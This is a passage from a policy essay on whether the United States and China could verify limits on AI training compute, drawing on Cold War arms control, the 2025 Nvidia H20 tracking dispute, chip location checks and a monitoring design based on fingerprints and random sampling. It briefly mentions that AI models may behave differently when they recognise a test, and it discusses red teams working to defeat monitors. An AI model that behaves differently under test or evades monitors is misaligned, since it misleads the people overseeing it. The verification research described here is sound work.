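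Soviet society was still closed in the 1970s, so this is reasonable evidence that rank matters. But parity seems to have made Soviet leaders more comfortable only with letting others count their weapons from outside the country, not with closer scrutiny. In 1970 Moscow refused to consider on-site inspection any further. In the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much information American satellites could pick up, it began to encrypt the radio signals its missiles sent during test flights.

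The American position also changed. Perry found that after July 1968 the United States was privately ready to accept limits without close inspection, though it officially demanded inspection until 1970. The country was as open as before and still at least as strong as the Soviet Union, but its satellites had become good enough to count launchers. Washington had apparently wanted inspectors mainly because it had no better way to find out what Moscow was doing.

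### A leader that was closed

The two countries swapped ranks in one class of weapon. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe, in 1977 and had at least 396 launchers by January 1985. The United States had no comparable missiles in place until the end of 1983. The talks about these weapons, which led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, are the nearest thing to a test of the two explanations.

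The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) is the American government's own account and favors the American side, but the offers it records are still informative. The United States, now behind, asked for equal limits on both sides, preferably at zero. The Soviet Union, now ahead, repeatedly offered terms that would have let it keep many SS-20s while the United States deployed nothing. In October 1986 it offered to freeze its shorter-range missiles if the United States froze its own at the current number, zero. The United States insisted on the right to match the Soviet total.

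Each government's position on limits fit its rank. The Soviet Union, which was ahead, asked for a freeze, and the United States, which was behind, asked for an equal ceiling. But both kept their earlier positions on inspection despite the change in rank, with the United States demanding it and the Soviet Union avoiding the details.

This case suggests that rank mostly determines which limit a government wants, while secrecy mostly determines how it feels about inspectors. The evidence is limited because the case covers only one class of weapon, the two countries were roughly equal overall, and both delegations had habits formed over decades. But it is better evidence than the years before 1962, when the two explanations predicted the same thing.

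### The Soviet change of 1986 and 1987

Then the Soviet Union changed its position on inspectors. The first sign was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement among 35 states about large military exercises in Europe. Harahan (2019) notes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that it let small teams of foreign officers inspect an exercise at short notice and gave the host no right to refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987.

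At the Reykjavik summit that October, Soviet leaders agreed in principle that inspectors could watch the destruction of missiles and check those that remained. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that Gorbachev went further in April 1987, offering Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough verification system than Washington was ready for.

The final treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. American teams could visit 130 Soviet sites within the first 60 days of inspections, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. Each side could also station up to 30 people at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for as long as 13 years.

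The Soviet Union had been roughly equal to the United States for more than fifteen years by then, so a change in rank does not explain the timing. Gorbachev, however, had begun opening up Soviet public life through his policy of glasnost. This seems to support the secrecy explanation, but the reasoning is partly circular, because admitting foreign inspectors is itself a form of openness.

Gorbachev also had reasons that had little to do with rank or secrecy. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to make a major concession in the talks. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued mainly that a scandal had weakened Reagan and that Moscow needed a bold initiative to get any agreement before Reagan left office.

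The terms also made inspection easier to accept. Zorin had objected in 1961 to foreigners studying the weapons a state kept, but under this treaty neither side kept any missiles of the banned kind. Under a training limit, however, states would still keep chips.

Few people expected the change. SIPRI had expected the two countries' differences over verification to persist "for the foreseeable future". Shearer was more hopeful, mainly because he thought parity would give Soviet leaders confidence, but even he expected progress to be slow and grudging. Three years later Moscow was offering more inspection than Washington wanted. This is probably a reason for caution about claims that Beijing would never admit inspectors.

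### American second thoughts

Americans had been enthusiastic about inspection partly because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Before the Soviet position changed, a senator suggested to William Colby, a former head of the CIA, that the United States might not want communists in its own defence plants. Colby replied that he wasn't sure Lockheed would like to see "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works", meaning the company's workshop for classified aircraft.

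In March 1987 the United States proposed that each side be able to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. Each possible way of cheating had led American officials to think of another, and they kept extending the inspectors' reach to cover it. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council staff called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, according to a participant's recollections in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016).

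Time reported around the end of August that some hard-liners had liked the proposal because they thought it would make Moscow reject a treaty. The FBI, the CIA and some allies opposed it because they feared Moscow would accept it. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". American negotiators scaled back the proposal that month.

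The administration said it no longer needed such broad inspections, because the Soviet Union had agreed in July to give up all the missiles instead of keeping some. That is a fair argument, since any missile found under a total ban is a violation, which makes the ban easier to enforce. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged that officials had also weighed the benefits of broad inspections against letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive facilities and privately owned property. The retreat was only partial, since Soviet inspectors did move to Utah.

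Much the same happened in the talks on chemical weapons. George Bush, then vice-president, presented an American draft treaty in Geneva on 18 April 1984, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The draft would have opened every military site and every site a government owned or controlled to international inspection at short notice. This covered practically all industry in the Soviet Union but left out most private companies in the United States. The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* traces the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" to this draft.

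Moscow condemned the idea at first, then proposed very strict inspections in August 1987. By that time Washington was having doubts. On 15 July 1991, the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in a new proposal for inspections on demand, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, objects that Washington had by then given up its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspection. Under the convention signed in 1993, a state can't refuse an inspection on demand, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see once they arrive.

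The INF excuse does not work well for chemical weapons, because a chemical plant can make both pesticides and nerve agents, so inspectors would still need to visit unexpected places under a total ban. The United States also hadn't fallen behind or become a more closed society between 1984 and 1991. The simplest explanation is that Americans were open about most things but kept some buildings as secret as anything in the Soviet Union, and began to worry about those buildings once inspections became a real possibility.

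For AI, then, we have to consider the particular places inspectors would enter as well as whether the country is open.

### Where the United States and China belong

The table places the Cold War cases by rank and openness. The United States and China each appear twice because their placement depends on what inspectors would look at.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahead** | United States, 1946–62. United States today, judged by its public life and its data center construction | Soviet Union in medium-range missiles, around 1980. United States today, judged by its leading AI laboratories |
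| **Behind** | United States in medium-range missiles, around 1980. China today, judged by the models it publishes | Soviet Union, 1946–62. China today, judged by its government and its chip supply |

Whether rank or secrecy decides, an open leader should ask for inspection first and a closed laggard should resist it. The predictions differ for closed leaders and open laggards. If rank decides, the closed leader should ask for inspection and the open laggard should resist it. If secrecy decides, the closed leader should resist inspection and the open laggard has little reason to mind it. In the medium-range missile talks, the closed leader resisted inspection and the open laggard asked for it, as the secrecy explanation predicts.

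If the same holds for AI, each government would resist inspectors mainly where it keeps its secrets, which would give the partial inversion described earlier some historical support. Whether a government preferred a freeze or an equal ceiling would still depend on its rank.

Much depends on whether American AI companies count as closed. Shearer thought the United States could hardly develop a forbidden weapon in secret, because officials would have to plan it, fund it and get it approved in public view. Most of the documents he had in mind existed because the government had to ask Congress for money. An AI company raises money from investors and customers, and it can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn that it exists. Its managers decide how much to publish about the weights, training data and methods, and they publish very little about their best models.

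In other respects these companies are more open than a Soviet missile plant was, because press coverage, staff turnover and the visibility of large data centers limit what they can hide. A Chinese analyst can therefore learn a good deal about an American company's computing power and roughly what its managers intend, but much less about how it trains its best model.

That difference changes what Beijing could gain from inspection. Soviet negotiators had little reason to want inspections in the United States, which published its defence budget, but Chinese negotiators have a better reason to ask for access to an American laboratory.

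American companies would also have their own reasons to refuse inspections. Shearer warned in 1984 that firms might resist inspections that could expose proprietary information, and that Washington should not accept inspections that helped Moscow advance technologically without a comparable benefit in return. A defence contractor's commercial and military secrets only partly overlapped, but an AI company's are largely the same, because the methods that keep it ahead of its American competitors also keep it ahead of China.

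## Would China treat compute transparency as spying?

Beijing would probably object most to disclosures that went straight to Washington, identified individual data centers and came before any limit on American training. It might accept some inspection. China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times, and in 1997 it agreed to let four neighbours check its troops near their borders. But it has never said how many nuclear weapons it has, and in 2025 its internet regulator treated a suspected tracking function in American chips as a security threat.

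### What Washington could learn from a declaration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China declared 3 million AI chips, sorted by model, and that 1.2 million of them were Nvidia's. If Nvidia's records showed legal sales of only 900,000, the other 300,000 must have been smuggled or resold without a license. Inspectors who read the serial numbers could find out who first bought them, and American prosecutors could pursue the dealers. Most of the remaining 1.8 million would have come from Chinese factories, whose output Beijing would also prefer to keep secret.

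Washington could use an accurate production figure to judge how well its controls on chipmaking machines were working. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress is considering tighter controls under a bill, the MATCH Act, that would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Knowing which factories were struggling would help officials decide which repairs to forbid.

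If the declaration also covered the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the Commerce Department could use its November rule on overseas data centers to cut off the foreign partners the declaration named.

Outsiders already know roughly how short of chips China is, but Washington would take an official total more seriously than an estimate. Supporters of export controls could cite a low total as evidence that the controls were working, or a high one as evidence that chips were getting through and the controls needed tightening, so it is hard to think of a total that would persuade them to loosen the controls.

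A list of users would be more sensitive than a total, because it could show which apparently civilian companies work for the Chinese armed forces. The United States could then add those companies to its trade blacklist. Satellites can already find most large data centers, so a list of sites would mainly reveal which ones hold the best chips. That information could help someone plan sabotage or choose which power stations and equipment suppliers to sanction. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, already warns about foreigners collecting this kind of information. In January 2026 it accused "anti-China" groups abroad of secretly mapping the country's terrain, natural resources and energy facilities, according to The Star's *China warns of covert mapping by foreign forces to steal sensitive geodata* (2026).

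Chinese law is another obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to include obtaining documents and data that bear on national security. Beijing could authorise disclosures under a treaty, but a Chinese company that answered an American questionnaire without authorisation would run a serious risk.

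### The summons of July 2025

China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip is the closest thing so far to a test of this question. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to comply with American export controls. The US government effectively banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July.

Meanwhile, members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises Senator Tom Cotton's original Senate bill, which gave exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere else or somebody tampered with it. A later House version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (15 July 2025), would have accepted several methods, including regular audits at the customer's site,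 certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

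On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor risks in the company's H20 chip. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features and that American AI experts considered Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting evidence.

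The regulator was reasoning from what Americans wanted and what they thought possible, and did not describe a hidden function that anyone had found in an H20. But its concern had some basis. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers to refer to the Chip Security Act, a bill that had support from both parties.

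Nvidia replied the next day that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). It went further in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post was also aimed at Washington, criticising "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to make such controls compulsory.

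Nvidia could not easily prove its denial. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its maker can change its behavior with a software update. Any monitoring device that the United States helped to design for an AI agreement would raise the same suspicion, and so would a Chinese device in an American data center.

### Security or industrial policy?

Many observers thought the affair was really about selling Chinese chips. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had said on television that the United States wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best chip, and talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese officials found some of his remarks "insulting". The internet regulator, the state planning commission and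 the industry ministry then stepped up their efforts to steer companies towards Chinese chips.

The order of events supports this reading. Within a week of Lutnick's remarks, and before it summoned Nvidia, the internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing H20 orders, according to Notebookcheck. A person close to the regulators told the Financial Times, as quoted by Fudzilla, that the remarks gave them "one more reason" to push Chinese chips, which suggests the push had already begun.

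Lennart Heim, then an AI researcher at RAND, told Bloomberg he thought Beijing was using uncertainty about its rules to "create a captive market sufficiently sized to absorb Huawei's supply", while still letting companies buy H20s to cover the rest of their needs (Bloomberg, carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand. The same report cites an estimate by Biden administration officials that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models. Beijing was therefore risking a substantial cost, whatever its motive.

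There is also evidence that the security concern was real. The state security ministry warned about backdoors in foreign chips and software on 21 July, ten days before the summons, according to Trivium China's *State security warns of “backdoors” in foreign tech products* (2025). In August the authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, and Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they discouraged it most strongly for government and national security work. A government that only wanted to help Huawei would have had less reason to single out that work.

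The two motives are hard to separate because they lead to the same policy. In its July warning, the state security ministry urged organisations that handle classified information to adopt "autonomous and controllable" Chinese chips, according to Chinascope. An official could issue such a warning because he believes American chips are unsafe or because he wants to help Huawei.

Later events fit Heim's reading better. Trump agreed to sell China the more powerful H200, but in early 2026 Beijing reportedly told customs agents to keep it out and told companies to buy it only when absolutely necessary, such as for research with universities, according to HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. An American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top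 US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them. If Beijing had firmly believed that Nvidia's chips were spying devices, it would probably not have let its largest internet companies install tens of thousands of them. Their gradual release looks more like an attempt by the government to manage supply.

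Even if China's fear of tracking was entirely sincere, the affair is only limited evidence of how it would view a treaty. China objected to a device that might secretly report to a foreign government, and it got nothing in return. Under an agreement, both sides would know what the monitors did, and the monitoring would cover American chips too. But Beijing would have to openly accept, on every chip, the kind of function it had accused Nvidia of hiding.

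### Location checks in late 2026

The American proposals are now closer to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to the record reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

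The committee's text is looser than the original bill. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets the department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, which could give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

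In July, Senate leaders were preparing to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the idea for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill and Trump has to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

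Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. American officials use the resulting records in export audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), told readers not to mistake the tool for a built-in GPS locator or a remote off switch.

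Nor is it precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers roughly 1,250 square miles, which is good enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has ended up in China but not to pick out a building. (An analyst with satellite photographs might manage the rest, if the circle contained only one large data center.)

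Beijing will have first encountered location checks as a way to enforce American export controls, which is a drawback for a future negotiator. If Washington later proposes the same technology to verify a training limit, Chinese officials can reasonably ask what has changed. Washington would have a better answer if both countries reported to a body other than the US Commerce Department.

### The Yinhe and the nuclear test ban

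China objected to American intelligence as a basis for inspection long before AI became an issue. In the summer of 1993, the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks, until inspectors opened its containers in the Saudi port of Dammam with American advisers present and did not find the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

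Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests opened in Geneva the following January. China had conducted about 45 tests by the end of the talks, compared with roughly a thousand by the United States, and it kept testing until July 1996. The draft treaty provided for a worldwide network of sensors and for on-site inspections after a suspicious event. American negotiators wanted the right to request an inspection based on data from their own satellites and other national technical means. China objected that only a few countries had such systems, so those countries could decide whom to accuse and might present espionage as evidence. It wanted requests to be based on data from the international network.

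The two sides also disagreed about how many votes on the treaty's 51-member executive council it should take to approve an inspection. A simple majority is 26 votes, and China preferred a two-thirds majority, which is 34. They settled on 30. The treaty also lets states cite evidence from national technical means if they collected it in keeping with international law, a condition meant to exclude ordinary spying.

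China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, 24 September 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The treaty isn't in force, so nobody can use it to demand an inspection in either country. China does host stations in the treaty's monitoring network. Chinese institutions run them, and every signatory can have the network's data. China has therefore accepted sensors on its soil when it operates them itself and receives other countries' readings in return.

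An AI agreement would revive the argument about evidence. If American satellites photographed what looked like an undeclared data center in western China, the two governments would need a rule on whether the photographs justified a visit. Excluding such evidence would make hidden sites much harder to catch, because they would have none of the agreement's own monitors.

### Chemical plants and border troops

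China has accepted far more intrusive checks on its chemical industry. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original member in 1997, declared former weapons facilities and has since hosted hundreds of inspections, many of them at commercial plants. During the negotiations, it worried that governments would abuse inspections on demand to gather unrelated intelligence. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so China has not faced the kind it feared most.

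China had good reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention even if it disliked inspectors. Every member gives up chemical weapons completely, so no country has a lead to preserve. The inspectors work for an international agency that also inspects American plants. Members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and Japan must destroy the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

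The United States also restricted inspections. In the 1998 law implementing the convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples out of the country.

A less famous treaty may be more relevant to training limits. In April 1997 China agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, exchange data and allow inspections. China could keep up to 130,400 troops in the zone, and the other four could keep the same number between them. Unlike chemical weapons, the troops were limited rather than eliminated, so the inspections covered the forces each side kept. Zorin had refused this kind of inspection in 1961.

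China negotiated this equal ceiling with its neighbours, and no world body ran it. But China's relations with Russia were improving quickly, and ordinary troops near a border are less secret than the state of a chip industry.

### Why China hides its warheads

China has consistently refused nuclear transparency. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that it had about 600 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. Chinese officials argue that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and point out that China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

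Secrecy also protects a small arsenal, because an enemy can't be sure of destroying missiles it can't find. A country with thousands of warheads can safely disclose much more.

In 2020 the first Trump administration asked China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, answered that China would gladly take part as soon as the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen. This was an extreme limits-first position, in which all the early limits would fall on the leading power.

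SIPRI put China's arsenal at about 320 warheads that year, and it nearly doubled over the next five years. American and Chinese officials held one round of arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. As with the Soviet Union, catching up has not yet made China noticeably more willing to open up, although it is still far from parity.

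The survival argument applies less well to compute. China can protect a truck-mounted missile by moving it and keeping its location secret, but secrecy about location can't protect a data center that satellites can see. Anyone who predicts that Beijing will be as secretive about chips as about warheads has to explain why it would benefit as much from secrecy.

### Do equal limits make the difference?

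The cases fit fairly well with the rule that China accepts inspection when it has agreed to the same limit as everyone else and the information does not go only to a rival.

| Case | Had China accepted an equal limit? | Who would get the information? | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | Yes, a total ban | An international agency | Hosts inspections |
| Border troops, 1997 | Yes, an equal ceiling | Four neighbours | Agreed to inspections |
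| Nuclear test monitoring | Signed, but not in force | Every signatory | Hosts sensors, after bargaining over inspections |
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | No | Saudi Arabia and the United States | Accepted a search under protest |
| Warhead numbers | No | Mainly the United States | Refuses |
| Suspected chip tracking, 2025 | No | Possibly the United States | Summoned the manufacturer |

The border agreement suggests that an equal limit matters more than a large multilateral body, but six cases are not strong evidence. In every case China resisted, the United States is the main recipient of the information, and those cases also tend to involve China's most valuable secrets. Perhaps Beijing distrusts Washington, in which case an equal limit would not be enough to get American inspectors into Chinese data centers.

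The rule also isn't quite "limits first". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors began work within weeks of its entry into force, while members had ten years to destroy their weapons. China let inspectors in once the limit was legally binding, without waiting for the United States and Russia to finish complying. For AI, this suggests Beijing might accept monitoring that started on the same day as an equal training ceiling, but would resist a chip census that came first as a test of good faith. This forecast rests on a small and mixed record, and no Chinese official has stated this position.

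### A Chinese case for verification

Some Chinese scholars think verification should start early. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued for this in August 2026 in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong (2026) says of the common suggestion to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, "The logic is sound, but the order is wrong." Dong argues that Cold War arms control went ahead without trust because seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections meant that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

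According to Dong, Beijing sees safety tests that American institutions design around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington, in turn, finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification, however sincere the pledge may be. Dong proposes that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere work together now to build the technical tools for verification.

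The American verification-first position puts verification before limits, whereas Dong wants it before trust and does not discuss whether it should also come before limits. The proposed checks would test how finished models behave, such as whether they can write attack code or deceive people, and examine records of what they did after release. They would not reveal how many chips anyone has. Dong also wants outsiders to be able to check without seeing model weights or trade secrets, which would protect American laboratories at least as much as Chinese ones.

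Dong's history is a little generous, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not inspect each other's missile sites until the late 1980s. But Dong is realistic about AI, and warns that verifiers must assume states will try to evade checks. Dong also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), followed on 24 November. In it, twelve Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn AI governance goals into specific claims that outsiders can check. They present verification as a way for countries to pursue "shared AI safety commitments" with more confidence that others are keeping them. They say workable arrangements will need more research and the involvement of public authorities.

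Chinese scholars are more cautious about military matters. Sun Chenghao, also of the Tsinghua center, writes that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons, along with problems of verification and mistrust, will make mutual transparency hard to achieve soon. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he recommends starting in less sensitive areas, such as assessing the risks of losing control of advanced AI. His colleague Xiao Qian suggests discussions about safety testing and better communication about serious incidents. Compute would fall somewhere between those subjects and nuclear weapons in sensitivity, and Beijing would have to decide which it resembles more.

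### Who would decide in Beijing

These scholars don't speak for the state, but they have ties to it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was the founding head of the Tsinghua center. Since 2019 the center has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. Officials can use such talks to hear American ideas and try out their own without committing themselves. An English-language article by a Tsinghua professor in favour of verification is reasonable evidence that the authorities tolerate the idea, but not that they have adopted it.

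China's foreign ministry has sounded open to cooperation throughout 2026, welcoming the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. Its officials also led China's side in the 2024 Geneva talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who complain that China sent diplomats to those talks instead of technical experts. They suspect that Beijing will use further talks mainly to object to export controls.

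Over the same period, the state security ministry has warned Chinese citizens and companies that foreigners want their data. In April it publicised cases of leaked semiconductor technology and stolen data, and said that supply chain security was crucial to the economy (Global Times, *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks*, 2026). In June it warned that services giving Chinese users access to American AI models might leak data abroad (The Star, *Leaks and backdoors*, 2026).

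The two ministries do not directly contradict each other. Diplomats talk to foreign governments about risks that both countries share, while the security ministry warns a domestic audience about spies. Neither was responding to a proposal for compute transparency. The security ministry's job is to catch spies, so its warnings would be alarming whatever the government thought of arms control. American counterintelligence officials issue similar warnings.

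But those warnings cover much of the information a compute agreement would require: the locations of power facilities, details of chip production and data leaving the country. The internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry, which acted together on the H20, would also have a say, as would the armed forces if the agreement covered their chips. A Chinese diplomat who agreed to a chip count in principle would still have to persuade several agencies at home that it was not the espionage they had warned about. If the state security ministry began to distinguish agreed monitoring from spying, that would be much better evidence of a change in Chinese policy than another article by a professor.

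## Can the two sides avoid choosing an order?

The two governments might avoid choosing an order in four ways. They could research monitoring methods together, use checks that reveal very little, trade small steps of roughly equal value, or start limits and inspections at the same time with the crude methods that exist today. A Chinese official who would never hand over a list of data centers might still agree to joint research, because helping to design a monitoring device would reveal nothing about China's chips and would not oblige the United States to stop training anything.

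### Building the tools together

Engineers have begun testing monitoring equipment on real AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with equipment that records network traffic and repeats some of the calculations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Negotiators would probably learn more from the failures than from a successful demonstration, since any monitor used in an agreement might have to withstand a state's best engineers.

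Amodo describes no Chinese role in either pilot. After the H20 affair, Beijing would probably distrust a monitor that only Westerners had designed and tested. In their joint paper, Shih and colleagues therefore consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that some methods are more mature than others.

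Those labels fit the methods now in development fairly well. Oversight by auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers needs the least new technology but lets outsiders see the most. Mathematical proofs can confirm a claim while revealing almost nothing else, but they take a lot of computing. Monitors can also be attached to a data center's infrastructure, such as its cables and power supply. They could be cheap to run, but each side would have to trust whoever built them, so the two sides have a good reason to build them together.

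Amodo's historical model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan to compare their methods. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons but had not ratified it, mainly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. The joint research helped them ratify it in 1990, but they had agreed on the limit fourteen years before the experiment.

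An earlier attempt to settle the science first went worse. In August 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed that a network of about 180 control posts could police a test ban. A few months later, the American government produced new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the Soviet government at first refused to reopen the findings. Something similar could happen with AI if, two years into a joint project, American engineers announced that they had found a way to fool the monitor. The Chinese government would be more likely to believe them if Chinese engineers had been on the red team.

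The two countries could also work separately and share some of their findings. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel", and suggests sharing limited information about emerging threats and good ways to detect dangerous abilities. This would protect secrets better than a joint laboratory would. It seems less suitable for developing monitoring devices, because each government would eventually have to rely on equipment installed in the other's data centers.

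Joint research suits the United States as a first step, because American companies could keep training while it continued. China would get a say in the design and learn how the monitors work, though both countries would also learn how to evade them. If the project stopped halfway, neither country would have disclosed any chips, but China would have spent the time waiting for a limit on the United States. China could reasonably ask for a deadline after which the limit would take effect even if the research was unfinished. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed timetable in 1955 for much the same reason.

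### Showing that a cluster isn't training

The most useful tools would let a country prove one claim without revealing much else, such as that a cluster of chips is only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones. In the earlier example of an equal ceiling, the leader had 6 units of compute that it could not use for training. It might want to use them to serve customers, and the laggard would want proof that the leader was doing only that.

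*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design. A simplified version would work like this:

1. The company gives the monitors a digital fingerprint of each model it plans to run. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the number, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record fingerprints of the questions going into the machines and the answers coming out. The company keeps the originals.
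3. The monitors later choose some of these records at random, so the company can't know in advance which ones they will check.
4. The company loads the weights and the chosen questions into a sealed computer with no outside connection. The computer confirms that the fingerprints match, runs the questions again and compares the answers.
5. The monitors learn only whether everything matched.

The other government never receives the weights. But the company has to trust that the sealed computer won't leak them, and the monitors have to trust that the company hasn't rigged it. Harack and colleagues propose running calculations of this kind in a data center that both sides have verified.

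Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in a sample of n is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record, whether the company holds a million records or a billion. If only 0.1 percent are false, the monitors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

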